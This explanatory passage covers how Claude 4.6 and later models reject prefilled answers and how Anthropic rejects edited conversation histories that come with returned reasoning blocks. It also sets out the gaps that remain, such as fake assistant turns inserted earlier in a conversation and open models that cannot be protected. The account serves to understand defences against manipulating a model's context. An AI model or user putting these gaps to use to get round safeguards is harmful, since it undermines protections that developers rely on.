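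Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept prefilled answers, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from the software company Agno. A user's forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, quotes a June 2026 error message stating that the conversation must end with a user message.

This rule blocks prefilling without relying on any internal signal. It cannot protect open models, because anyone who runs one controls all the text it receives. By itself, it also does not stop someone from inserting invented assistant answers earlier in the conversation, as long as the last message is from the user.

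Anthropic separately limits changes to earlier messages. According to its *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 return an error if a developer edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later turn. This makes it harder to rewrite a real conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed. As described, the check depends on that returned reasoning, so it does not rule out every invented history.
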